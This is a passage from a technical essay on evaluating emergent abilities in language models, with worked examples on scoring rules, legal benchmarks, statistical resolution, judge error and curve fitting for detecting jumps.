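Du and colleagues reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a falling Brier score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned anything about the task. Consider two models that ignore four-option questions altogether. One always puts all its probability on option A, and the other gives each option 25%. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, the first averages 1.5 and the second 0.75. The second scores much better only because it lacks the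 first model's unfounded confidence. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the score for guessing and count only scores below it as improvement. They worked out the equivalent baselines for the four LaMDA tasks on the graph, assuming that Schaeffer's group had divided each score by the number of options. Only the largest LaMDA model beat the baseline, as it would if the ability had emerged at that size. Berti and colleagues add that one of the four tasks had shown no jump under the original metric either.

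Schaeffer's group also chose metrics that created jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks of various sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as network size increased. When they counted the share of photographs with an error below a fixed limit, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. This proves that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model.

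### Thresholds that remain under smoother metrics

Wei and colleagues anticipated the argument in their 2022 survey. They warned that scoring long answers by exact match can make small improvements look like emergence, but they considered this at best an incomplete explanation. Jumps also occur in classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Strict scoring of the final answer also does not explain why the intermediate steps in multi-step problems suddenly become better than chance.

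They also rescored some results themselves. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell as model size increased, even among LaMDA models whose ordinary scores were no better than chance. In three other checks, on tasks where the model writes out an answer, the jump remained under every metric BIG-Bench provides, including BLEU and ROUGE, which give credit for text that partly matches a reference.

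However, partial credit does not guarantee that scores change gradually. BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words, and a model that gets each word right with probability p gets a run of four right with probability about p⁴. Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that one version of ROUGE drops sharply when the error rate per token rises from 5% to 10%. Before using a metric for this check, a tester should work out how its score changes as errors fall steadily.

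Du and colleagues had much denser data. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saving a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on twelve benchmarks. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

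Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option stayed at the level of guessing, then began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score improved earlier, but it did not fall below 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. Scores on a reading test with a similar format rose from the beginning, so the multiple-choice format alone cannot explain the flat stretch. They suspect that the exam questions were harder.

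This is good evidence that a threshold can remain when the metric changes. But scores only begin to improve at the threshold and then climb gradually, so the finding meets Du and colleagues' definition of emergence without showing the near-instant transition that Schaeffer's group had in mind. The value of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' text and tokenization, and the MMLU average does not show whether legal questions have the same threshold.

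Berti and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. How well the models learned the biographies changed abruptly at a certain model size, and also at a certain share of biographies in the mix. Both changes remained when the researchers measured loss. Models may learn specialised law in a similar way, since one state's statutes make up a tiny share of web text.

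### One legal question under five scoring rules

A later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), explains why steady improvement in prediction can produce erratic exam results. It follows individual multiple-choice questions through each step of the scoring. The following invented question illustrates the steps.

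A company's office lease forbids assignment without the landlord's consent but does not mention a change of control. A buyer acquires all the company's shares. Does the sale need the landlord's consent?

- A: Yes, because a sale of all the shares assigns the lease.
- B: No, because the tenant is still the same company.
- C: Yes, because a new owner always needs a new lease.
- D: No, because a landlord can never restrict assignment.

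Under the usual US rule, the answer is B. Suppose five models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, assign these probabilities to the four letters. The rest of the probability goes to other tokens.

| Compute | A | B | C | D | Log-probability of B | B's share of the four | Brier score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5% | 5% | 3% | −3.00 | 25% | 0.77 | Wrong |
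| 10 | 4% | 10% | 4% | 2% | −2.30 | 50% | 0.34 | Right |
| 100 | 50% | 20% | 6% | 4% | −1.61 | 25% | 0.96 | Wrong |
| 1,000 | 44% | 40% | 3% | 3% | −0.92 | 44% | 0.55 | Wrong |
| 10,000 | 12% | 80% | 2% | 2% | −0.22 | 83% | 0.04 | Right |

The scoring starts from the log-probability of B, which rises by the same amount at every step, so a forecaster could easily have extended the trend. Turning it back into a probability keeps the models in the same order. The next step discards everything except the four options:

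share of B = P(B) / (P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D))

The trend breaks at this step because B's share also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The third model gives B twice the probability that the second did, but it gives A far more, so B's share falls by half. The Brier score is calculated from these shares, so it fluctuates too. Accuracy depends only on which option is most probable. The rank correlation with compute is 1 for the log-probability, 0.62 for B's share, 0.50 for the Brier score (with its sign reversed) and 0.29 for accuracy. A tester who left out the second model would see three failures followed by a success.

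The fourth model shows how much information is lost in the last step, when only the most probable answer is scored. It gives the correct answer, B, 40% but is scored as wrong because it gives A 44%. If it had spread the other 60% evenly over A, C and D, it would have been scored as right with the same 40% on B.

The 2024 paper measured this effect in five families of openly available models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. Its main example is ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. For about 90% of the questions, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated above 0.75 with training compute. Normalising over the answer options reduced that share to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, and switching to accuracy weakened the correlation again. The other benchmarks had similar patterns.

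Such swings don't necessarily cancel out over hundreds of questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the result only if one of them is nearly as probable as the correct answer. If many questions have a wrong option that attracts models of about the same size, average accuracy will stall at that size and then rise quickly. Bar exam questions could be prone to this, since their wrong options are meant to tempt candidates who half know the rule.

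The log-probability of the correct answer is therefore the easiest of these scores to forecast, but it is not the best measure of legal ability. Between the first and third models, B's probability quadrupled while A's rose sevenfold. The models may simply have been learning that a letter should come next. Du and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier study, which found that the probability of correct options rose smoothly. They point out that the wrong options were becoming more probable too. B's share is the better score because a multiple-choice test measures whether a model can tell the right option from the wrong ones.

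This also helps to reconcile the two sets of findings. Du and colleagues' continuous metrics compare the options with one another, so they can stay flat while the log-probability of the correct answer improves. A tester who saves the probability of every option can calculate all these scores and see at which step a jump appears. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that forecasters might predict accuracy by fitting a separate trend to each wrong option of each question, but left open whether these trends can be extrapolated.

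### Partial credit for open legal work

A memo has no fixed set of options, so the equivalent of a continuous metric is a score for its parts. The tester needs a verdict on every criterion, and can then use the same verdicts to calculate an all-pass rate, a criterion pass rate or a weighted score.

In Legal Research Bench, Drozdov and colleagues give each criterion a weight of 1, 2 or 3. The weighted pass is the share of the total weight that an answer earns. The weighted pass and the all-pass rate can give very different impressions of the same change. Access to research tools raised Claude Opus 4.8's weighted pass by about a third, from 63.0% to 85.4%, and its all-pass rate almost fivefold, from 8.7% to 42.9%.

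One benchmark question shows what each score leaves out. A Virginia haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers under a contract that makes its payments "absolute and unconditional". The cooling fails, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the company wants to know whether it can stop paying the leasing firm. The marking sheet has 12 criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid authorities but missed one criterion. Kimi K2.6 met every criterion but cited no authority, so it failed a separate check of sources. Grok 4.3 cited three authorities and met criteria worth 76% of the total weight. All three answers fail under the all-pass rule, although a lawyer would have to fix quite different things in each.

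The next decision is what should earn credit. Nagl recommends giving points for arguments and requirements met, because points for results alone reward guessing and penalise defensible alternatives. In an open version of the lease question, a marker could give one point for noticing the restriction on assignment, two for explaining that a share sale leaves the tenant the same legal person, two for checking how the lease defines "assign", and one for a conclusion that follows. A model that guesses "yes" or "no" without giving reasons would average half a point out of six, or 8%, compared with 50% if only the conclusion counted.

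Nagl also recommends yes-or-no criteria, since graders agree on them better than on finer scales. With enough criteria, the total score can still show small improvements without a judge having to choose between 6 and 7 out of 10. A program should add up the points, because language models make mistakes with sums.

Alternative solutions are harder to score. Suppose that issue A carries four points and issue B six, and that B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate who defensibly answers no has no reason to discuss B. Marking that answer out of ten penalises a legitimate solution, but marking it out of four can give full marks for less work. Nagl leaves this choice to the examiner, who must make it in advance. A test of emergence must apply the same rule to every model. Otherwise, if larger models choose the shorter route more often, the marking could hide an improvement or create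 a false one.

### High marks for unusable answers

Partial-credit scores can rise smoothly for a long way before any of the answers are fit for use. Suppose the scoring sheet for the trailer question had two criteria worth 3 points, four worth 2 and six worth 1, for a total of 20. An answer that missed three 1-point criteria would score 85%. So would an answer that got everything right except a central conclusion worth 3 points, and told the company to stop paying. The second answer could put the company in default, because this kind of contract generally obliges the customer to keep paying whatever happens to the equipment.

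One remedy is to give no credit unless the answer meets every central criterion, and partial credit after that. This brings back a threshold, but it distorts scores far less than 60 criteria do. If there are two central criteria and a model meets them independently, improving from 80% to 90% on each raises the share of qualifying answers from 64% to 81%. Nagl similarly advises examiners to define in advance which errors should make an answer fail. On the Polish procurement exam, the automatic marker gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three judgments that the committee had given 8 to 37 and failed for fundamental errors.

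Even a careful marking sheet may not rank answers correctly. In an experiment Nagl describes, practising attorneys assessed answers that researchers had deliberately written at three levels of quality. When the attorneys compared answers in pairs, their preferences matched the three levels almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.91. When they used marking sheets, the correlation was 0.15. The levels were artificial and nobody had validated the sheets, so the result does not show that partial credit fails in general. But a curve based on scores from an untested sheet could be smooth because the sheet barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

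Partial credit needs a baseline, as the Brier score does. The weakest model in Legal Research Bench scored 42.6% of the available weight without looking anything up, so a score in the forties on that test is not evidence of research ability. Nagl proposes testing a marking sheet on answers whose quality is already known. An empty answer, an answer on another topic and a copy of the facts in the question should score close to zero, and padding a real answer should not raise its score. If copying the facts scores 30%, a model that improves from 10% to 30% may have learned only to repeat the question.

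## How many tasks and attempts a finding needs

Weak models can score zero because the marking rule is strict or because the test has too few tasks to catch their rare successes. Suppose that five successive models can complete 0.05, 0.2, 0.8, 3.2 and 12.8% of legal tasks, a fourfold gain each time. On a test of 120 tasks, they would typically complete 0, 0, 1, 4 and 15. The first two models would look incapable and the last two would seem to have gained a new ability, although the pace of improvement never changed.

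### What a score of zero allows

The resolution of a test is the smallest success rate that it can tell from zero. If a model has a success rate of p and its results on different tasks are independent, it fails all n tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 120 tasks the bound is 2.5%.

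| Tasks, all failed | Success rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The first row matters because Artificial Analysis also breaks down its results on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark by practice area, with five tasks in each. A model that fails all five tax tasks might still be able to complete nearly half of similar tasks.

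When Artificial Analysis launched its version in July 2026, 13 of the 28 models completed none of the 120 tasks, though most of the 28 met a majority of the criteria. The four best models' scores on criteria and on whole tasks imply an exponent of 27 to 30 in the formula p^L. With an exponent of 28, a model that met 80% of criteria would complete about 0.2% of tasks, so it would complete none of the 120 in roughly four out of five runs of the test. The 13 zeros therefore show that these models rarely finish a task perfectly, but not that they lack legal ability.

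The usual error bars don't show this uncertainty, because their standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n) with the observed score as p, is zero when the score is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that these error bars are also generally too narrow for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For a score of zero, the upper end of the Wilson interval is z²/(n + z²) with z = 1.96, which gives 3.1% for 120 tasks. This is slightly higher than the one-sided bound of 2.5% because a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error in each direction.

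### Extra attempts cannot replace extra tasks

Ten attempts at each of 120 tasks make 1,200 attempts. If all of them fail, the formula reduces the bound to 0.25%, but this bound is correct only if every task is equally hard for the model.

Two models could each complete 2.5% of tasks on a single attempt, one because it has a 2.5% chance on every task and the other because it always completes one task in forty and never completes the rest. A test with one attempt per task cannot tell them apart. With 100 attempts per task, the first model would complete 92% of the tasks at least once and the second still only 2.5%. A tester who sees 1,200 failures can therefore rule out success rates above 0.25% for the first kind of model, but only those above 2.5% for the second.

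Real tasks can vary widely in difficulty. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) reanalysed public results in which Llama-3-70B-Instruct attempted each of 140 competitive programming problems 10,000 times. It never solved 87 of them. Testing more tasks gives a better picture of how difficulty varies, and making more attempts at each task reveals smaller chances of success, so neither can replace the other.

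### PassUntil

The best-known attempt to measure very small success rates is PassUntil, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. The tester has the model answer one question repeatedly until r answers have passed a check. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and capped K at 10,000 or 100,000, depending on the task.

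They trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and found success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in small models that ordinary tests would have scored as zero. These rates rose steadily with size. To predict the largest model's score, they fitted the smaller models' results with

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the parameter count and c and α are fitted constants. This has the same form as the curve in Schaeffer and colleagues' derivation. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, they predicted 5.987% for the largest model in one series, and it scored 5.990%. The prediction was much less accurate for a task that asks for the title of a film described in emoji, which researchers often cite as a case of emergence. There they predicted 0.31% and the model scored 0.26%.

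Hu and colleagues showed that success rates can rise steadily with model size even while scores appear to be zero. But their largest model still failed the film task more than 99% of the time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rise stays smooth up to useful scores. On five of eight other tasks, success rates rose faster with model size than the formula allows. On the remaining three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts per question.

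The estimator also overstates success rates, by the largest factor when they are low, which makes a steep rise in the curve look gentler. With r = 1, the average estimate for a true success rate of 1% is 4.7%, because a lucky early pass gives a very high figure. The average estimate is nine times too high for a true rate of 0.01%, but only 1.4 times too high for 50%. Stopping at two or more passes and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes the bias, provided that the tester doesn't reach the cap.

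PassUntil works only if a model can't pass by luck, which excludes multiple-choice questions. For the same reason, Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words. In legal work, a grader's mistakes have the same effect as lucky guesses. If an AI grader wrongly passes one faulty memo in 1,000, no number of attempts will reveal a true success rate of 0.01%.

Cost is the other obstacle. In July's launch results, Claude Fable 5 cost about $18.90 per legal task, so 10,000 attempts at a single task would cost about $189,000. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cost about $0.02 per task, so 10,000 attempts at all 120 tasks would cost about $24,000 before marking. Testers mostly need this method for weak models, which tend to be cheap to run.

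### Newer ways to estimate rare successes

Later work tries to use fewer attempts. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) predict pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. They assume that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each task. They also use more of the attempts on the tasks that look hardest, because success after many attempts depends almost entirely on those. Their predictions came closer to the results of 10,000 real attempts per task than those of earlier methods.

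Singh and Singh show how much such forecasts depend on the assumed curve. Using the data on 10,000 attempts, they asked what a tester with 16 attempts per problem could conclude about 1,000 attempts without assuming any curve. In four cases, the highest failure rate at 1,000 attempts compatible with the 16 attempts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. In one of the four, under one way of treating problems with no recorded success, the beta curve predicted a failure rate at least 85 times too low. A forecast beyond the number of attempts made should therefore state the assumed distribution.

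Other researchers look for rare behaviour across many inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) searches for inputs that make a rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate for favouring them. In small models, this worked better than plain random sampling. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) extends the search to commercial models and to behaviour such as runaway answers. Neither method transfers easily to a fixed set of contracts, where the aim is to learn whether the model can do those tasks, not which inputs bring out a behaviour.

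### Is 14.2% better than 7.5%?

Claude Fable 5 led the July results with 14.2%, which Artificial Analysis described as "almost double" the next best models' 7.5%. These percentages correspond to 17 and 9 completed tasks out of 120. The standard errors are

√(0.142 × 0.858 / 120) = 3.2 points, and √(0.075 × 0.925 / 120) = 2.4 points

Fable leads Claude Opus 4.8, one of the two models that scored 7.5%, by 6.7 points. Because the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 4.0 points. The difference is about 1.7 times its standard error (z = 1.7), short of the 1.96 needed at the 95% level. Its 95% interval runs from −1 to +14 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

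This test doesn't account for both models having attempted the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models task by task, since the same tasks are usually hard for both and a paired comparison cancels out that shared difficulty. For pass or fail results, the standard paired test is McNemar's, which counts only the tasks that one model completed and the other didn't. Its result depends on how many of Opus's nine tasks Fable also completed, which the total scores don't show.

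| Completed by both | Only by Fable | Only by Opus | p-value (exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 11 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 17 | 9 | 0.17 |

Fable's lead is significant at the 95% level (p < 0.05) if the two models have completed at least seven of the same tasks. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good.

In Legal Research Bench, Drozdov and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, while GPT-5.5 passed 39 that Opus failed. Pairing the results by question, so that only these disagreements count, reduces the standard error of the difference from about 3.4 points to 2.3, but the difference is still not significant. Even with 413 questions, only two of the twelve adjacent pairs in the ranking differ at the 95% level.

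Those figures cover only the choice of questions. Drozdov and colleagues ran each model once per question, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also specifies for the legal benchmark. A model might pass different questions on a second run.

### When the marker is wrong

Experts disagree about single criteria, as examiners do about whole exam scripts. In Drozdov and colleagues' check of their judge, attorneys agreed on 83.4% of the individual criteria. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

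κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The attorneys reached 0.64. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) reports only 0.42 for four military planners who graded written analyses of invented crises.

GPT-5.4, the AI judge that Drozdov and colleagues chose, matched the attorneys' majority verdict on 87.4% of criteria, wrongly passed 5.6% and wrongly failed 7.0%. These figures don't show that it is better than an attorney because, as Nagl points out, such studies compare the judge with a majority but the humans with one another, and a majority is easier to match. A majority verdict can also exclude legitimate views. In a study of the Thai bar exam that Nagl describes, three examiners read the same answer differently, and none of 26 AI judges reproduced the defensible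 minority reading.

Under all-or-nothing marking, a judge's mistakes compound across criteria, just as a model's do. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of satisfied criteria, independently of one another, even a perfect model would score only 55% on tasks with 60 criteria. Averaging the task scores of three such judges, as Artificial Analysis does in its current version, makes the score steadier but leaves its expected value at 55%. A majority vote on each criterion would raise it to 98% if the judges made their mistakes independently, and by less if they tended to make the same mistakes. Real errors do cluster, since in the same check GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys on 86.7% of whole answers, far more than would be expected if its errors on individual criteria were independent.

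Judges can also change during a study, which matters when a tester marks a series of models over months. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), replacing version 3.1 of the Mistral-Small model with 3.2 changed 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that severity shifted in all five version changes it examined, and not always in the same direction within one model family. Judgments can shift even when the tester changes nothing. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge began to label answers differently, probably because the program that connected to it had updated itself and added text to every prompt. The researchers then locked the program to one version and re-marked the affected answers on a single day.

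### Faulty criteria

Harvey removed 17 impossible criteria from its private set of 120 tasks. If those tasks average about 60 criteria each, as the public ones do, the 17 were about 0.24% of all criteria and could lower a criterion pass rate by at most about 0.24 percentage points.

The 17 faulty criteria could lower the all-pass rate far more. If each was in a different task, 17 tasks were impossible to pass, and even a perfect model would have scored 103 out of 120, or 86%. If all were in one task, the limit was 99%. If every task had one faulty criterion, under 2% of all criteria would be faulty, but no model could score above zero.

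Such a limit matters little while the best models complete a quarter of the tasks. As models improve, it could make progress seem to stall, and removing the bad criteria would then produce a jump in scores. Vals AI avoided this by rerunning every model after the correction.

### Questions that share a matter

Error bars are too narrow when questions come in groups. Five questions about one lease are not five independent tests, because a model that misreads the lease may fail all of them. For equal groups of m questions with a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, the effective number of questions is n divided by the design effect,

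1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 24 contracts, five questions on each and a correlation of 0.4 between results on the same contract, the design effect is 2.6. The 120 questions then give about as much information as 46 independent ones, and the upper bound on the true success rate after a score of zero rises from 2.5% to 6.3%. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large when the calculation accounted for grouping.

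The same problem arises when a tester pools models. Drozdov and colleagues collected results from 13 models on each question and found a correlation of 0.40 among them, so their 5,369 answers give about as much information on the difficulty of an area of law as 930 independent answers would. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues treat each of their ten scenarios as one unit, although the scenarios contain 1,257 criteria. Their intervals are wide enough to overlap for neighbouring models in the ranking.

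### Planning the test

A tester can settle most of these questions before the first run.

1. Choose the lowest success rate that would count as having the ability, and divide 3 by it. Detecting a rate of 1% takes about 300 independent tasks. If several tasks must share a matter or statute, multiply by the design effect. Tasks are expensive, since each question in Legal Research Bench took about four hours of attorneys' time, so 300 would take about 1,200 hours.

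2. Choose the smallest difference between two models that matters, δ, and check that the number of tasks is large enough to detect it. For an 80% chance of detection at the 95% level, Miller's formula is

   n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the two models' true success rates. The σ² terms are the average variance between attempts at the same task, and K is the number of attempts each model makes at each task. A tester can estimate the variances from a pilot run with several attempts per task. With single attempts, a tester would need about 200 tasks to detect a gap like that between 14.2% and 7.5% if the two models' results overlapped as in the third row of the McNemar table, and about 340 if the results were not paired by task.

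3. Set the number of attempts from the same pilot. If tasks range evenly from impossible to certain, a second attempt cuts the variance of a model's score by a third and four attempts halve it, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Three to five are usually enough, with more for weak models that score zero.

4. Use at least three judges from different developers, take a majority vote on each criterion, and compare the result with the verdicts of at least three experts on a few hundred criteria. Fix the judges' versions and prompts. Have them re-mark the same small set of stored answers at every round, so that a drift in marking shows up separately from a change in the models.

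5. Ask a professional who did not write the marking sheet to produce an answer that meets every criterion, and inspect every criterion that all the models fail in the pilot. If a fault turns up later, correct it and re-mark every model.

6. Choose enough models to measure the width of the jump. If the claim is a rise within a tenfold increase in compute, models ten times apart cannot test it. Models about three times apart leave one or two inside the rise, and at least three more should lie below it to establish the flat stretch. More tasks make each model's score more precise, but they say nothing about what happens between two models.

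Testing eight models on 300 tasks, with three attempts at each task, takes 7,200 runs. This would cost about $46,000 before marking at $6.35 per task, the price of GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting in Artificial Analysis's current version. A tester who can't afford this should raise the success rate that counts as having the ability, and say so in the claim.

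## Testing for a jump with fitted curves and forecasts

After a tester has marked every model's work, someone has to decide whether the scores contain a jump. Two people can disagree about the same graph, so the decision needs a formula, a comparison of fitted curves or a forecast, which at least gives everyone the same answer from the same data.

### The emergence score

The quickest check is a single number that comes from BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated it for all of the collection's tasks to look for possible cases of emergence. For scores y₁ to yₙ, in order of model scale, it is

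emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

The sign is positive if the highest score comes after the lowest, and negative if it comes before. The denominator is the size of a typical step between neighbouring models. A high value means that the total change is much larger than the typical step, which happens when most neighbouring models barely differ and one pair differs a lot.

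The table applies the formula to four invented series of six models.

| Series | Scores (%) | Range | Typical step | Emergence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 5, 6, 5, 7, 45, 50 | 45 | 2 | 22.5 |
| Even | 5, 14, 23, 32, 41, 50 | 45 | 9 | 5 |
| Unevenly spaced models | 5, 6.5, 8, 9.5, 48.5, 50 | 45 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Early plateau | 5, 27, 49, 50, 49, 50 | 45 | 1 | 45 |

In the abrupt series, the squared steps are 1, 1, 4, 1,444 and 25. Their median is 4, which has a square root of 2, so the series scores 45 / 2 = 22.5. The even series scores 5, so the formula correctly separates the two.

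The formula fails on the other two series. In the third, performance rises by exactly 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute, with no jump. The four smallest models are within a factor of two of one another in compute, but the fifth has 400 times the compute of the fourth. The formula uses scale only to put the models in order, so it treats this gap like any other. As a result, it gives the straight line a higher score than the abrupt series. A simple fix is to divide each step in performance by the number of factors of ten in compute between the two models, which gives 15 every time. The fourth series climbs steadily over three models and then levels off. The small steps on the plateau outnumber the large ones and pull the typical step down to 1, so this gradual rise gets twice the score of the abrupt one.

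Small tests can also make the formula divide by zero. This happens if the scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 and 40%, because the typical step is zero. Another problem is that the formula's result depends on the number of models. A perfectly even rise gives a result equal to the number of steps, which is 5 for six models and 10 for eleven.

GPT-3's three-digit addition has an emergence score above 80, partly because the largest model is thirteen times the size of the next largest, while each of the others is about twice the size of the one before it. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics had high emergence scores. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that the score "only suggests emergence", so they also used Jason Wei's hand-labelled list.

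### A smooth curve against a broken one

A more informative test fits two curves to the scores and asks which describes them better. The smooth candidate is the logistic curve with a floor F and a ceiling A:

y = F + (A − F) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x is the logarithm of compute, m the midpoint and k the steepness. The broken candidate is a step, with one constant score below a threshold and a higher constant score above it. The smooth curve has four numbers to fit and the step has three (two levels and the threshold).

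A fitting program chooses the numbers that make the observed results most probable. More flexible curves tend to fit better whether or not they are right, so the comparison has to penalise them. A common way to do this is Akaike's information criterion,

AIC = 2q − 2 ln P

where q is the number of fitted numbers and P the probability of the observed results under the best-fitting curve. The lower value wins. By convention, a difference of less than 2 means little and one of more than 10 is strong evidence.

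Suppose each model in the abrupt series of six used ten times as much compute as the one before, and the tester gave each model 200 tasks. A smooth curve with a floor of 5%, a ceiling of 50% and a steepness of about 5 passes within one point of every score. A step from 5.75% to 47.5% passes within 2.5 points, which is inside the test's margin of error. The two AIC values differ by about 0.3, so the scores are not enough to distinguish a smooth curve from a break, even though the series looks like a textbook jump. Testing one more model, halfway between the fourth and fifth on the logarithmic axis, could distinguish them, because the smooth curve predicts a score of about 22% there, while the step predicts either 6% or 48%.

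In the invented results on change-of-control clauses, the fifth of the eight models found 38% of the clauses, while the fourth found 9% and the sixth 74%. A smooth curve fits all eight scores to within about two percentage points, whereas the best-fitting step function is off by 26 points for the fifth model. The smooth curve also has a lower, and therefore better, AIC, by more than 140. The rise still met the standard for suddenness that the tester had set in advance.

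As two models on either side of the rise get closer in scale, the gap between their scores shrinks toward zero on a steep S-curve, but at a discontinuity a gap remains. Testing a finite set of models cannot prove a discontinuity, because an S-curve with a large enough k can come arbitrarily close to a step. It can show at most that the rise is narrower than the difference in scale between two tested models.

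The difference matters for safety because a steep curve gives some warning. On the smooth curve for the abrupt series, a model with a third of the compute at the midpoint would score about 8%, three percentage points above the floor. A developer who tested closely spaced models on several hundred tasks could notice that increase, but one whose models differed tenfold in compute could miss it.

The number of models a tester needs depends mainly on how many fall inside the rise. A curve with four fitted numbers can pass close to almost any four rising scores, so testing it takes at least five models. On the smooth curve above, scores go from 10% to 90% of the full rise over about a sevenfold increase in compute. To put two models inside that range without knowing where it lies, the tester has to space models about 2.7-fold apart in compute, which takes nine models to cover 10^21 to 3 × 10^24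 FLOP. It takes less compute to start with widely spaced models and then train a few more in the gap where the scores rise.

### Measuring unpredictability

The stricter definition of emergence also requires that nobody could have predicted the rise. To test that, a forecaster fits a curve to the smaller models' scores without seeing the larger models' scores, uses the curve to predict them, and measures the error. In the change-of-control example, the forecast for the sixth model was 56 points too low.

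One accurate forecast, made by a method fixed in advance, refutes the claim that the rise was unpredictable. But a failed forecast shows only that one method failed to predict that far ahead, and another method might have worked. The forecaster should also compare the forecast's error with the noise in the test and with the error from a trivial forecast, such as assuming that the next model will score the same as the last.

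Forecasts of this kind often have no usable trend to extend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier study of 46 tasks that had related scores to pretraining loss with the formula

y = a × e^(c × L) + b

where y is performance on the task, L is the loss, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, followed it closely. On the other 28, performance fell as models improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend or followed an S-curve. Lourie and colleagues call the last pattern breakthrough scaling and note that an S-curve is hard to extrapolate. Where the curve has a break, the formula that describes the small models simply does not apply to the large ones.

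The 39% is the share of tasks that fit a particular formula, not the share of forecasts that came true. Most of the irregular patterns are not jumps, so these figures do not mean that 61% of abilities are emergent.

Small changes in the experiment also altered the patterns. On one task, models trained on one body of text improved sooner than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web pages. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean trend in the other's. The groups' setups differed in several ways, including the number of answer options. Scores on another test, BoolQ, seemed to have no trend in one set of results because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

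Some irregularity probably comes from badly trained small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how far each update shifts the model's parameters. They trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters and tried to recover the scaling law for loss from the smallest ones. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Good settings are rarer for small models: 7.9% of combinations came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who carefully tunes only the largest model could therefore make the small ones look worse than necessary and produce a jump that better training would have smoothed out.

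### Using fine-tuning to find the threshold

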